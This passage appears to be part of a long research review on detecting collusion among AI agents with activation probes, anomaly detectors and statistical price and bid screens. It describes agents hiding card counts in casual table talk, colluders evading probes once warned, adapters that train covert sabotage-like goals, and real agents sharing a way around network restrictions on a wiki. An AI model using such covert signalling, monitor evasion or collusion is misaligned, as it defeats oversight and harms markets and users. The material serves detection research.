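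The second part, Transfer, has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The third part, Stego, is a blackjack game in which one colluder counts the cards and secretly signals the count to a partner, who bets more when it is high. The pair invents a new code before each of 20 games. In one game, the counter complained about the weather when the count was negative, asked a casual question when it was neutral and spoke enthusiastically about the table's luck when it was high.

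They trained a probe on each of four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), using only the Core committees, and then applied it unchanged to the other tasks. They tried five group scores. Besides the two above, there was one that measured how similar the agents' activations were, and two that used further classifiers trained on features of the group. The November 2026 version of the paper reports these AUROCs:

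| Model | Blackjack: best score | Blackjack: worst score | Transfer: best score | Transfer: worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The headline result, an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for the best method in blackjack, depends on picking the method after seeing the answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity score reached 0.99 and the next best method reached 0.77. An auditor who had chosen the similarity score in advance would have done no better than chance on Qwen3-32B's Transfer tasks, where it was the worst of the five methods.

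Performance was also weaker at a low false-positive rate. On Llama-3.1-70B's Transfer tasks, the best method had a power of 38 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That false-positive rate is uncertain, because there were only 36 honest runs. Even if a method flagged none of them, its true rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

Language models that read only the table talk did worse than the probes unless they were given examples of a similar scheme. Without examples, Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 games with collusion, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the 20 honest ones. Given examples of the committee conversations used to train the probes, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11 of the 20 games with collusion and no honest ones. Given examples of card counting with other codes, it made no mistakes, so the messages did contain evidence of the signalling.

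Some codes barely worked. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42, and it was negative in 3 of the 20 games. Rose and colleagues kept those games because the agents were still trying to collude. The near-perfect AUROCs therefore cannot depend entirely on successful communication. Something else, possibly the instruction to collude, also distinguished the colluders.

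### Collusion that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues ran a test without such instructions, using the work-checking task that Cahyono also studied. In this task, two agents cannot show each other enough evidence to justify accepting work. At least one agent accepted work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five group scores, all trained on the instructed committees, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. The other two reached 0.64 and 0.73.

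This is the closest the probes have come to a test on tacit collusion, and the result is hard to interpret. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly. A language model that read the agents' justifications and later reflections found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes released with the original study of this task and got an AUROC of 0.50. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two studies used different episodes and different texts, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

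A second experiment imitated an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board during a security test. In 1,152 runs of four agents each, only four agents in total posted a solution for others to use. The best AUROC was 0.74, but with so few positive cases it means little. The researchers had also trained the probe on Qwen3-32B and truncated its activations to fit GPT-OSS-120b, although the same position in two models' activations need not represent the same thing. They describe the result as exploratory.

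### Distance from normal activations

A detector can also work without learning what collusion looks like. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. They scale the activations of known-normal agents to a length of one and average them to get a prototype μ. For a new agent with activations h, the divergence is

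δ = 1 − (h/‖h‖) · μ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If the prototype were (1, 0) and the agent's scaled activations were (0.8, 0.6), δ would be 0.2. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold that the researchers set on validation data.

The team designed AcMAS to find agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through malicious prompts or injected messages, and did not test it on tacit collusion. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines power with the share of flagged agents that were compromised and equals 1 for a perfect detector. When all agents acted in synchronised rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94, compared with 0.72 for detectors that analyse the network of messages between agents. When agents acted at irregular times, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the message-network detectors scored 0.38.

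In the synchronised version, AcMAS also updates the prototype after each round, combining 70 per cent of the old prototype with 30 per cent of the average for agents it has just classified as normal. This helps the prototype follow ordinary changes in a conversation, but colluders that change slowly enough to stay below the threshold could gradually move it towards themselves.

### The instruction or the decision

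In NARCBench, only the colluders were instructed to collude. Rose and colleagues tried to keep their probes from relying on differences in the prompts. They varied names, writing styles and motives, and they gave all four agents identical text when asking for the final vote. But each agent also had its own standing instructions, and the colluders' instructions contained the secret plan, which the model had processed before it computed the activations the probes read.

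As another check, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance. This makes it less likely that the main probes found an accidental difference, but it cannot show whether those probes detected the instruction, because neither half received it.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding decliners, agents that are told to collude but refuse. Their benchmark reuses the 50 committee cases with groups of three to eight agents, in which any number of agents except all of them can collude. In a second task, reviewers decide whether to approve a flawed change to a program. Most of the agents run on Qwen3-14B.

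The published detectors could barely separate colluders from agents that declined to collude. A probe trained by the NARCBench method had an AUROC of 0.46. AcMAS, which Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild because its code was not public, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of decliners. It also flagged 76 per cent of agents that had an honest reason to coordinate privately, but only 19 per cent of agents with no extra instructions.

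They then trained a stronger probe with decliners and honest coordinators among the negative examples. It separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00. But the decliners' prompts included an extra note stating that they had decided not to take part, so the probe might have been detecting that note instead of collusion.

To find out, the researchers deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages, then ran the model again on the same public messages. A model's activations depend on all the text before the current token, so the deletion changes them even though the public messages stay the same. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On code review and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

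This drop might exaggerate how much the probe relies on the instruction, since the deletion also gives the probe a kind of input that was not in its training data. Two other results, which involved no deletion, support the same conclusion. When colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the assigned option, the probe still flagged 59 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 90 per cent when they acted. In another version, which recalculated the group score after every round, the alarm usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived.

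A probe that detects an instruction adds little if the auditor can read the agents' prompts, because the instruction is already visible there. The probe can still be useful if an attacker has secretly inserted the instruction.

### Answers that leak and evidence that never appears

Evaluations can also give away the answer by showing the detector the outcome. If researchers count an episode as collusion only when every colluder votes for the assigned option, a detector with access to the votes needs little other information. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags a committee if anyone votes for that option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Language models that read the conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

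The control is to calculate every score before the vote and to count both failed and successful attempts. A pricing experiment would need the same precaution. If researchers labelled markets as collusive because prices were high, a detector given the prices would appear highly accurate even if it could not distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices.

It is less clear how much this leak affected NARCBench. Mohsin and Rahman say that its committee results use activations from after the vote. In an appendix to the November version, Rose and colleagues say they averaged activations over the three rounds of discussion before the vote, but elsewhere in the same appendix they say they measured them at the vote itself. On the Transfer tasks, they use activations from the final response, which in code review includes the agent's vote.

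The comparison with monitors that read messages can also mislead. In 57 per cent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the assigned option before the vote, so even a perfect detector of such arguments would have found nothing. Most of the attempts without a public argument failed, and they made up only 19 per cent of the successful attempts.

The control is to estimate how much the public messages could reveal before comparing a probe with a text monitor. Mohsin and Rahman labelled the option each message supported and trained a classifier on each agent's position in every round. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this classifier flagged 5 per cent of attempts and the stronger probe flagged 86 per cent. In the same test, a word-count classifier flagged 20 per cent and the best language-model judge flagged 25 per cent, so wording and tone contain evidence that positions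 alone do not. Mohsin and Rahman are therefore wrong to treat the position classifier's result as a ceiling on what readers of the public record could detect.

The 57 per cent also shows why the definition of an attempt matters. The benchmark counts any group with an instruction to collude as an attempt, even if the colluders never argue for the assigned option. A probe that detects the instruction will flag many of these groups, but an auditor interested in conduct might not want them flagged.

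### Probes trained on free choices

Researchers can separate the decision from the instruction by giving every agent the same prompt and letting it choose. In their honeypot, Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the scheme and said that taking part was entirely their own decision. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these two groups cannot rely on the instruction, because both received it.

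The table compares this probe with the earlier one, which learned from instructed colluders and decliners:

| Agents to be separated | AUROC: trained on instructed agents | AUROC: trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners, full prompts | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and decliners, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers, same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction is well above chance, so the activations contain information about what the agent decided. That score is still too low for a reliable alarm. When the instruction was present and honest agents were added to the training data, the best version flagged 45 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

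This probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, and Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe responds more to private agreement than to a covert aim. This is likely given their labels, which counted an agent as a joiner if it agreed in private or voted for the assigned option. An auditor using such a probe in a market would have to check whether it also flagged two companies' agents for agreeing on an ordinary delivery schedule.

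### Goals trained into the weights

An agent may collude without any instruction to do so in its prompt. Mohsin and Rahman produced such agents by changing the model's weights. They trained one add-on, or adapter, on colluders' replies after deleting the instruction from the context, and a second on the replies of honest coordinators. In ten new cases, agents with the first adapter voted for the worse option 96 per cent of the time, while agents with the second never did.

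The probe trained on instructed colluders and decliners separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. A text classifier trained on these same conversations reached 0.807, so the activations contained more evidence than the public messages.

The team's strictest comparison used only messages written before any colluder had argued for the worse option, publicly or privately. The first probe's AUROC was still 0.970, but the second's fell to 0.668, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.50 to 0.79. Only 133 of these messages came from agents with the collusive adapter.

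Neither probe worked well when the alarm threshold was set using the original committees. The first flagged every group with the collusive adapter, but also 21 per cent of groups with the honest adapter and 28 per cent of groups using the unmodified model. The second gave no false alarms but flagged only 14 per cent of the collusive groups. An auditor would have to reset the threshold using honest agents from the new setting.

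The experiment shows that a probe can detect something other than the words of an instruction. This could be a goal or a trace of the style of the replies used in training. The honest adapter controls for the extra training but not for differences between how colluders and honest agents write. The researchers also describe the trained behaviour as closer to coordinated sabotage than to collusion for gain, because the agents learned to push the worse option without any motive in their prompts.

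### Colluders that know about the probe

A warning can stop a probe from flagging colluders without changing how well it ranks agents. Suppose the alarm threshold is 2.5 and the four agents again score 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The probe flags the first two, who are the colluders. If a warning lowers every score by 1, the colluders score 2.0 and 1.6 and the honest agents −0.8 and −1.2. The probe then flags no one, but its AUROC is still 1 because every colluder scores above every honest agent.

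Mohsin and Rahman, as well as Rose and colleagues, report that Das and co-authors (2026) tested a probe on colluders in NARCBench after warning them that it was monitoring them. The probe largely kept its ranking performance, but its power at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test with their stronger probe. Its power fell from 87 to 71 per cent when all agents knew about the monitor, and to 55 per cent when colluders were also told to evade it. The false-positive rate fell to almost zero, because honest agents' scores dropped too. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost power, but an auditor can do this only with scores from honest agents that received the same warning.

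Rose and colleagues ran a milder test, telling every agent it was being evaluated. The average AUROC on Transfer and blackjack fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Deception Split but rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for the similarity score. Agents did not train against the probe in any of these three tests. A company that rewarded its agents for both high profits and low probe scores could give them much more practice at evading it than a single warning does.

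### What "intent" can mean here

"Intent" could refer to several things in these experiments: an instruction to collude in the agent's prompt, a goal of colluding that comes from the prompt or from training, or a decision to act on that goal. An agent that declines to collude has received the instruction but has not decided to act on it. An agent with the collusive adapter has the goal without being instructed. The first probe responds to both the instruction and the trained goal, but only weakly to the decision. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it mainly detects an active goal that the agent has not refused, though they say they have not tested this interpretation directly.

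An intervention offers some evidence that the model seems to use whatever the probe's direction represents when it colludes. When researchers removed that direction from colluders' activations as they wrote, collusion succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts instead of 41. Removing a random direction had no such effect. However, adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude, so whatever it represents is not enough on its own to produce a decision to collude.

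A probe for tacit collusion would have to detect something different again. A grim-trigger seller keeps no secret and has no agreement with its rival. It only plans to retaliate if the rival undercuts it, and none of these probes were trained on examples of such a plan. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has a "tacit" condition, but the agents in it hold a preference they are free to disclose, and the researchers count them as honest.

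A forced price cut could supply the missing labels. A tester could take many sellers that were given the same instructions and all priced high, make each seller's rival undercut it, and record which sellers punished the cut and later restored the high price. The tester could then train a probe on activations from before the cut to predict which sellers would respond this way. Because all the sellers would have seen the same prompts and similar prices, the probe could not distinguish them by instructions or price level. The tester would still need to test the probe in markets where a competitive seller also has reason to lower its price.

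### Who can use a probe

A probe needs a model's activations, which an auditor cannot get from prices and messages alone. Rose and colleagues list the parties that could obtain them: a company running its own group of agents, an evaluator testing a model before release, anyone running an open-weight model, and a provider monitoring its own closed model. An auditor with access to the weights and a complete log of the agent's prompts and messages can recompute the activations later, even if nobody recorded them at the time.

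An outside monitor of a market usually has neither the models' weights nor the complete logs, and each provider can examine only the agents that run on its own models. A group score could therefore omit some agents, possibly including colluders.

Even with full cooperation, the scores would not be directly comparable, because Rose and colleagues train a separate probe for each model and AcMAS needs a separate prototype for each. Before combining the scores, the monitor would have to put them on a common scale using honest agents built on each model. It would also have to trust the companies that supplied the scores, or have someone independent run the probes on the companies' systems.

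## Why honest agents get flagged, and how to control the error rate

A test that flags only 5 per cent of honest cases can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. The statistical reasons for these errors apply equally to tests for tacit and covert collusion. The data in this section come from human cartels, companies that bid on a blockchain, and AI agents that coordinated openly. None of these data measure how often a test wrongly flags pricing agents for tacit collusion.

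### When collusion is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 markets are collusive, and a test has a power of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 90 of the collusive markets and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of collusion after a flag = odds before × power ÷ false-positive rate.

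Here the odds rise from 1 to 99 before the flag to 2 to 11 after it. Chassang and Ortner express American standards of proof in the same way, as the rough odds of guilt that a court requires. The last column shows the highest false-positive rate at which a flag alone would reach those odds, if 1 per cent of markets are collusive and power is 90 per cent:

| Standard of proof | Odds required | Highest false-positive rate |
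|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of evidence | 1 to 1 | 0.91 per cent |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 2 to 1 | 0.45 per cent |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 to 1 | 0.09 per cent |

Rates this low are hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.09 per cent, a tester would need to test about 3,300 honest markets and flag none of them.

An authority can more easily improve the odds that a flag is correct by testing only markets it already has some reason to suspect. If 20 per cent of those markets are collusive, 82 per cent of the original test's flags are correct.

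Prevalence is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from the share of markets flagged. If a test with 90 per cent power and an assumed false-positive rate of 5 per cent flags 5.85 per cent of markets, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. But if the false-positive rate were actually 5.85 per cent, the test would flag the same share of markets without any collusion.

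### Testing every pair

Forty agents form 780 pairs. If all the agents are honest, a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent will flag about 39 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each test has a false-positive rate of 0.0064 per cent. The chance of even one false alarm among the 780 pairs is then at most 5 per cent.

The correction reduces the test's power. With 200 rounds of data, it raises the threshold for a significant correlation from 0.14 to 0.28. If a pair's true correlation is 0.25, its measured correlation would exceed the lower threshold about 95 per cent of the time and the higher one only about 34 per cent of the time.

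An analyst who can tolerate a few false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/780. It then flags that pair and every pair before it. If ten pairs have p-values of 0.0006, the limit for the tenth is 0.00064, so the procedure flags all ten. Bonferroni would flag none, because its limit is 0.000064. The basic guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests of pairs that share an agent may not meet that condition.

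Shuffling the records gives a threshold that accounts for this overlap. The analyst shuffles every agent's record, notes the largest correlation among all pairs, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that the largest correlation exceeds in only 5 per cent of shuffles. In auction data with 164 pairs of bidders, Xu and colleagues found a threshold of 0.088, compared with 0.036 for a single pair.

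The same method works for tests that search for a colluding group of unknown size. Forty agents can form more than a trillion groups, so dividing 5 per cent by the number of groups would leave almost no power. The analyst can instead record the highest group score in each shuffle.

### Checking again and again

A marketplace operator may want to test for collusion every week. Twenty independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction works if the operator fixes the number of checks in advance, but weekly monitoring of a marketplace has no natural end point.

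The HELIOS framework, which Rose and colleagues built for activation probes, includes a method that lets the operator check the evidence any number of times. The evidence score against the agents starts at 1. After each round, the operator multiplies it by the probability of what just happened if the agents are colluding, divided by its probability if they are honest. The alarm goes off only when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate, so a 5 per cent rate requires a score of 20.

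Suppose honest sellers choose the same price in half of all rounds and colluding sellers do so in 80 per cent. Each match multiplies the evidence for collusion by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Seven matches in a row raise it from 1 to 26.8, which sets off the alarm. A colluding pair would take about 16 rounds on average to set it off.

If the sellers are honest, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. The evidence then behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, who starts with 1 and never goes into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the average wealth exceed 1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game continues. However, with the same amount of data, this test has less power than one whose length the operator fixed in advance.

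The 5 per cent limit on false alarms holds only if the null hypothesis is right. If a public forecast makes honest sellers match in 60 per cent of rounds, the chance of a false alarm rises to between 26 and 32 per cent. If they match in 70 per cent of rounds, the evidence total tends to grow, and the alarm is certain to go off eventually. HELIOS keeps a separate total for each of several possible honest explanations and raises the alarm only when the lowest total reaches 20. This protects honest agents only if one of those explanations is correct.

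A long honest period also delays detection. In this example, the evidence would typically fall so far over 100 honest rounds that, if the pair then began to collude, the alarm would take about 130 more rounds to trigger. To shorten this delay, the operator could reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as a classical method called CUSUM effectively does. But each reset gives honest agents another chance of a false alarm, so the lifetime limit of 5 per cent no longer applies.

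Tests that produce only p-values can use the same method. Rose and colleagues describe a family of conversions, one of which multiplies the evidence by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.05 by 2.24, so four consecutive weeks at 0.05 would trigger the alarm. Each week's p-value must come from new data.

To monitor all 780 pairs at once, the operator can average their evidence and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. The average of several fair games is also fair, even if the games depend on one another, so the chance of any false alarm across all pairs and weeks is at most 5 per cent. If only one pair is colluding, its own evidence must reach about 15,600, which takes about 50 rounds instead of the 16 needed to reach 20.

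### Honest bidders that move together

These corrections deal with chance, but honest agents may also be dependent on one another. Xu and colleagues measured this dependence on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger grows one block of transactions at a time. Companies called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs added, and the seller takes the highest bid. The data cover 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

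The team correlated the residuals of the builders' bids. To see whether more data would reduce the correlations, they took 55 pairs that had bid together in at least 3,000 rounds and used different numbers of those rounds. The table gives the 95th percentile, the value that only 5 per cent of pairs exceed:

| Rounds used | Actual records | Shuffled records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
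| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Sampling error shrinks as the record gets longer, but the dependence between the bidders hardly changes. A screen that flags only 5 per cent of these pairs needs a threshold of about 0.9, however much data it has. Xu and colleagues call this level the ambient floor.

Much of the dependence comes from operators that run several bidding identities, which is lawful and common on Ethereum. One operator ran six. Identities with the same operator had a median correlation of 0.906. Removing the pairs that two sets of ownership labels attributed to the same operator lowered the floor to 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50. That is still about 20 times the threshold needed to account for sampling error alone across all pairs after 20,000 rounds.

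Colluders could therefore profit without standing out. Xu and colleagues estimate from the bids that five colluders with a correlation of 0.50 would take about 4.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue.

The exact floor is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, removing identities with the same operator lowers it only from 0.916 to 0.905. The lower figure of 0.50 assumes that builders that submit together share infrastructure, so it is too low if some of those builders actually compete. The remaining pairs are also not proven honest. Xu and colleagues call them "lawful-or-unattributed", and the labels covered only 9 of the 39 builders over the 24 days. If some of these pairs were colluding, the floor for honest bidders would be lower than estimated.

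The floor also differs between markets. Block builders do not run language models, and how much honest agents depend on one another varies with what they share and how much of it the auditor can observe. The operator of an AI marketplace could ask each company who owns its agents and where it gets its models and forecasts, then compare suspicious pairs of agents with honest pairs that share the same things.

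The team also tried a purely statistical correction, removing the five strongest patterns shared across the builders' bids. This lowered the actual 95th percentile only to 0.825 and raised the 95th percentile for shuffled records from 0.114 to 0.233. The correction left most of the dependence in place and made the screen less precise.

### Counting independent bidders

Five pairs of Ethereum identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and rarely replaced each other as the highest bidder. Xu and colleagues would expect the same pattern from separate bidders colluding through a shared secret key, but each pair belonged to one operator. A screen for this kind of collusion would flag these pairs first. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that distinguishes colluding bidders from one operator with two identities, so they suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead.

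Their measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. For four equal bidders, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If two of them turn out to have the same operator, it rises to 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 0.375. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would be equally concentrated. On one day of Ethereum auctions, with shares based on how often each bidder led the bidding, the results were:

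| How bidders were counted | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Grouped by operator labels | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Grouped by labels and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

This is useful even if nobody has broken a rule, because a seller facing six identities run by one operator has less competition than it seems. Correlation can also help find common operators when labels are missing. It separated pairs with the same operator from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.951. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.754 to 0.993, because the known pairs came from only six operators.

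Grouping by similar bids alone was unreliable. The increase in the index ranged from 63 to 189 per cent depending only on the order in which the algorithm considered tied pairs. At one threshold, the algorithm split a single operator's five identities and merged two operators labelled as separate. A marketplace should therefore get ownership from its registration records where it can and use correlations to look for omissions in those records.

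An authority can count the independent sellers in a market to see where tacit collusion would be easier to sustain, because sellers need less patience to resist undercutting when there are fewer of them. The count does not detect such collusion, since three independent sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents from different companies can also behave similarly because their models make similar errors. Xu and colleagues report that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models, but different models were almost uncorrelated in their own bidding experiment. They suggest that competent models approach the same right answer in forecasting, while bidding has no such answer.

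Suppose two sellers use different models to forecast demand, and forecast errors account for half the variance in each seller's price residuals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77 and nothing else links the sellers, their residuals would have a correlation of 0.385, which is above the threshold of 0.28 for 780 pairs and 200 rounds.

Prices would probably be less correlated than the models' forecast errors. If every model gives an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, they are all wrong by the same amount, which can increase the correlation between their errors. The outcome cannot affect prices that the sellers had already set. An auditor can account for some of the remaining correlation by asking several models to forecast demand from the same public data and adding those forecasts to the regression.

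### Agents on a German wiki

A faulty null model can make ordinary behaviour look like collusion, as a recent analysis of real agents shows. In September 2026, a group of investigators called the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents had used a small German wiki as a message board. The agents, which described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research, posted about 18,000 times over six weeks. They shared answers and a way around a restriction on their network access. Because they communicated in openly readable posts, the case provides no evidence about tacit collusion.

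Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time. The plan was to count the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. A permutation test would then shuffle the agents' names across the edits and recount the pairs.

In the first version, the program discarded every pair made by the same agent before shuffling the names, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling put the same agent on both sides of some pairs, which lowered the count of pairs from different agents. The p-value was about 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles, and it would have been just as low for independent agents.

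Suppose agents A, B and C each edit a page twice on the same day. The six edits form 15 pairs, of which 12 involve different agents. If the analyst keeps only those 12, the observed count of different-agent pairs is 12. After the agent labels are shuffled among the six edits, each of those pairs has a 12/15 chance of involving different agents, so the average count is 9.6. The three agents appear coordinated, although the data contain no evidence of coordination.

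Murtuza noticed the mistake because the observed count exactly equalled the number of pairs. The corrected test selected pairs without looking at the agents' names. It left out agents with fewer than five edits, and it also left out eight general pages, such as the front page, that almost every visitor edited. Including those pages would have increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so the pages would have dominated the result.

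Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6 per cent) involved different agents. This was significantly fewer than chance would produce (p = 0.001), which means edits by the same agent clustered together. Agents often made several edits in a row to a page they were building. A one-sided test for coordination would have missed this pattern, so Murtuza recommends testing in both directions and reporting which direction the data support.

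The agents may still have coordinated despite the corrected result. A search for terms such as "relay" and "confirmed" identified 4,320 edits as messages between agents. The permutation test had little chance of detecting such coordination. If its 606 agents had all edited equally often, about 99.8 per cent of randomly labelled pairs would have involved different agents, so coordination could have raised that share by only 0.2 percentage points.

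Errors in preparing the data can also hide coordination. Murtuza's first search for messages used general words such as "send" and "reply" and found only 33 edits. Page names also differed between two of the files, so the program initially matched none of the 5,217 deletions to a page's history. After this was corrected, it matched 3,969 of them.

Testing the whole procedure on data with a known answer would catch many such mistakes. An auditor can shuffle the agents' names and then run every step, including the selection of pairs. A valid test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent should flag about 5 per cent of these shuffled records. Murtuza's first version would have flagged practically all of them. The auditor should also add some artificial coordination to check that the procedure can find it.

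### Tests that competitive firms pass

Another way to protect honest agents is to use a safe test, which competitive firms are almost certain to pass once there is enough data. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) requires this to hold even if a firm's rivals are colluding.

The condition about rivals matters because an unsafe test can help a cartel. In an example from Ortner and colleagues, firms with no costs bid for contracts, and the buyer pays at most 1. Two firms with a discount factor below one half cannot sustain high bids on their own. But if a regulator investigates both when the winning bid shows a structural break, they can bid 1 and threaten to bid 0 forever if either undercuts. Carrying out this threat would cause a break and lead to a large penalty from the regulator, so neither firm undercuts.

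A safe test cannot serve this purpose, because a firm can pass it by competing, whatever its rivals do. Bajari and Ye's test for correlated residuals is safe if honest firms' private costs are independent, as the test assumes. Their test of whether firms respond to costs in the same way is unsafe, because an honest firm bidding against a cartel may have reason to bid differently from its members.

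Tests that are less likely to flag honest agents are also less able to detect collusion. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. The paper estimates, with 95 per cent confidence, the largest share of bids that could be competitive. When the test checked only whether firms would have gained by bidding 0.08 per cent more, that share was 87 per cent.

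They then added a check for tied bids and another for whether firms would have gained by bidding 2 per cent less, which would have raised their chance of winning from 22.6 to 66.2 per cent. For a firm that bids 100 and has costs of 95.24 (a markup of 5 per cent), the lower bid would increase expected profit per auction from 4.76 × 0.226 = 1.08 to 2.76 × 0.662 = 1.83. With all three checks and an assumed markup of at least 2.5 per cent, at most 40 per cent of the bids could be competitive. The tests' greater power came partly from the markup assumption, since a firm with almost no margin would lose money by cutting its bid.

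Cartels can also learn to pass these tests. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed a random group of Japanese firms evidence of illegal bid rigging. The firms changed their bids, and the test no longer rejected the hypothesis of competition, but other evidence suggested that they were still colluding. Ortner and colleagues expect cartels to adapt in this way, but show that a safe test can still reduce collusion by ruling out the most profitable bidding patterns.

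For AI agents, "safe" is narrower than "honest", because an honest agent can still fail the test if it does not maximise its current profit. One example is a bidder that always adds a fixed margin to its costs.

### When two tests agree

An auditor can reduce false alarms by flagging a market only if two tests both flag it. Suppose each test has a power of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and their errors are independent. Together they flag 81 per cent of collusive markets and 0.25 per cent of honest ones. If 1 per cent of markets are collusive, 77 per cent of the joint flags are correct, compared with 15 per cent of the flags from a single test.

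This improvement can disappear if the tests share a confounder, a hidden cause that makes both tests flag honest markets. Suppose 4 per cent of honest markets have a common supplier that the auditor doesn't know about, and both tests always flag these markets. Each test also independently flags about 1 per cent of the other honest markets, so its overall false-positive rate is still 5 per cent. The joint false-positive rate is now 4 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent, only slightly below the rate for one test, and only 17 per cent of the joint flags are correct.

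Residual correlation and mutual information are likely to fail together in this way, because both use prices adjusted for the same known costs. Rose and colleagues mention *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) as a framework that combines several tests of agents' outputs or behaviour without examining the models' internals. Tests combined in this way can still share confounders if they rely on the same records. An activation probe and a monitor that reads prompts can likewise both flag an agent that refused an instruction to collude.

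Combining a price screen with a forced price cut is more informative than using the screen alone. A hidden shared supplier can make two sellers' prices move together, but it affects the copies of the market with and without the cut equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The forced cut can also lead to false flags, because a competitive seller may lower its price in response. The best way to learn how often both tests wrongly flag the same market is to run them on the same set of honest markets and count the cases where both raise a flag.

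Ortner and colleagues show that combining a safe test with any other test is safe if a market is flagged only when it fails both. An auditor can therefore start with an unsafe screen that is easy to run, then apply the safe test only to the markets that fail the screen. Flagging markets that fail either test is safe only if both tests are safe.

The HELIOS method of multiplying evidence can also combine tests, but only if each test adds new evidence given the other's result. Averaging the evidence is valid however the tests depend on each other. If two tests on the same market produce evidence of 30 and 6, their product is 180, well above the trigger of 20, while their average is 18 and would not trigger the alarm. If both null hypotheses leave out a hidden supplier, each test's evidence would already be too high, and averaging could not correct it.
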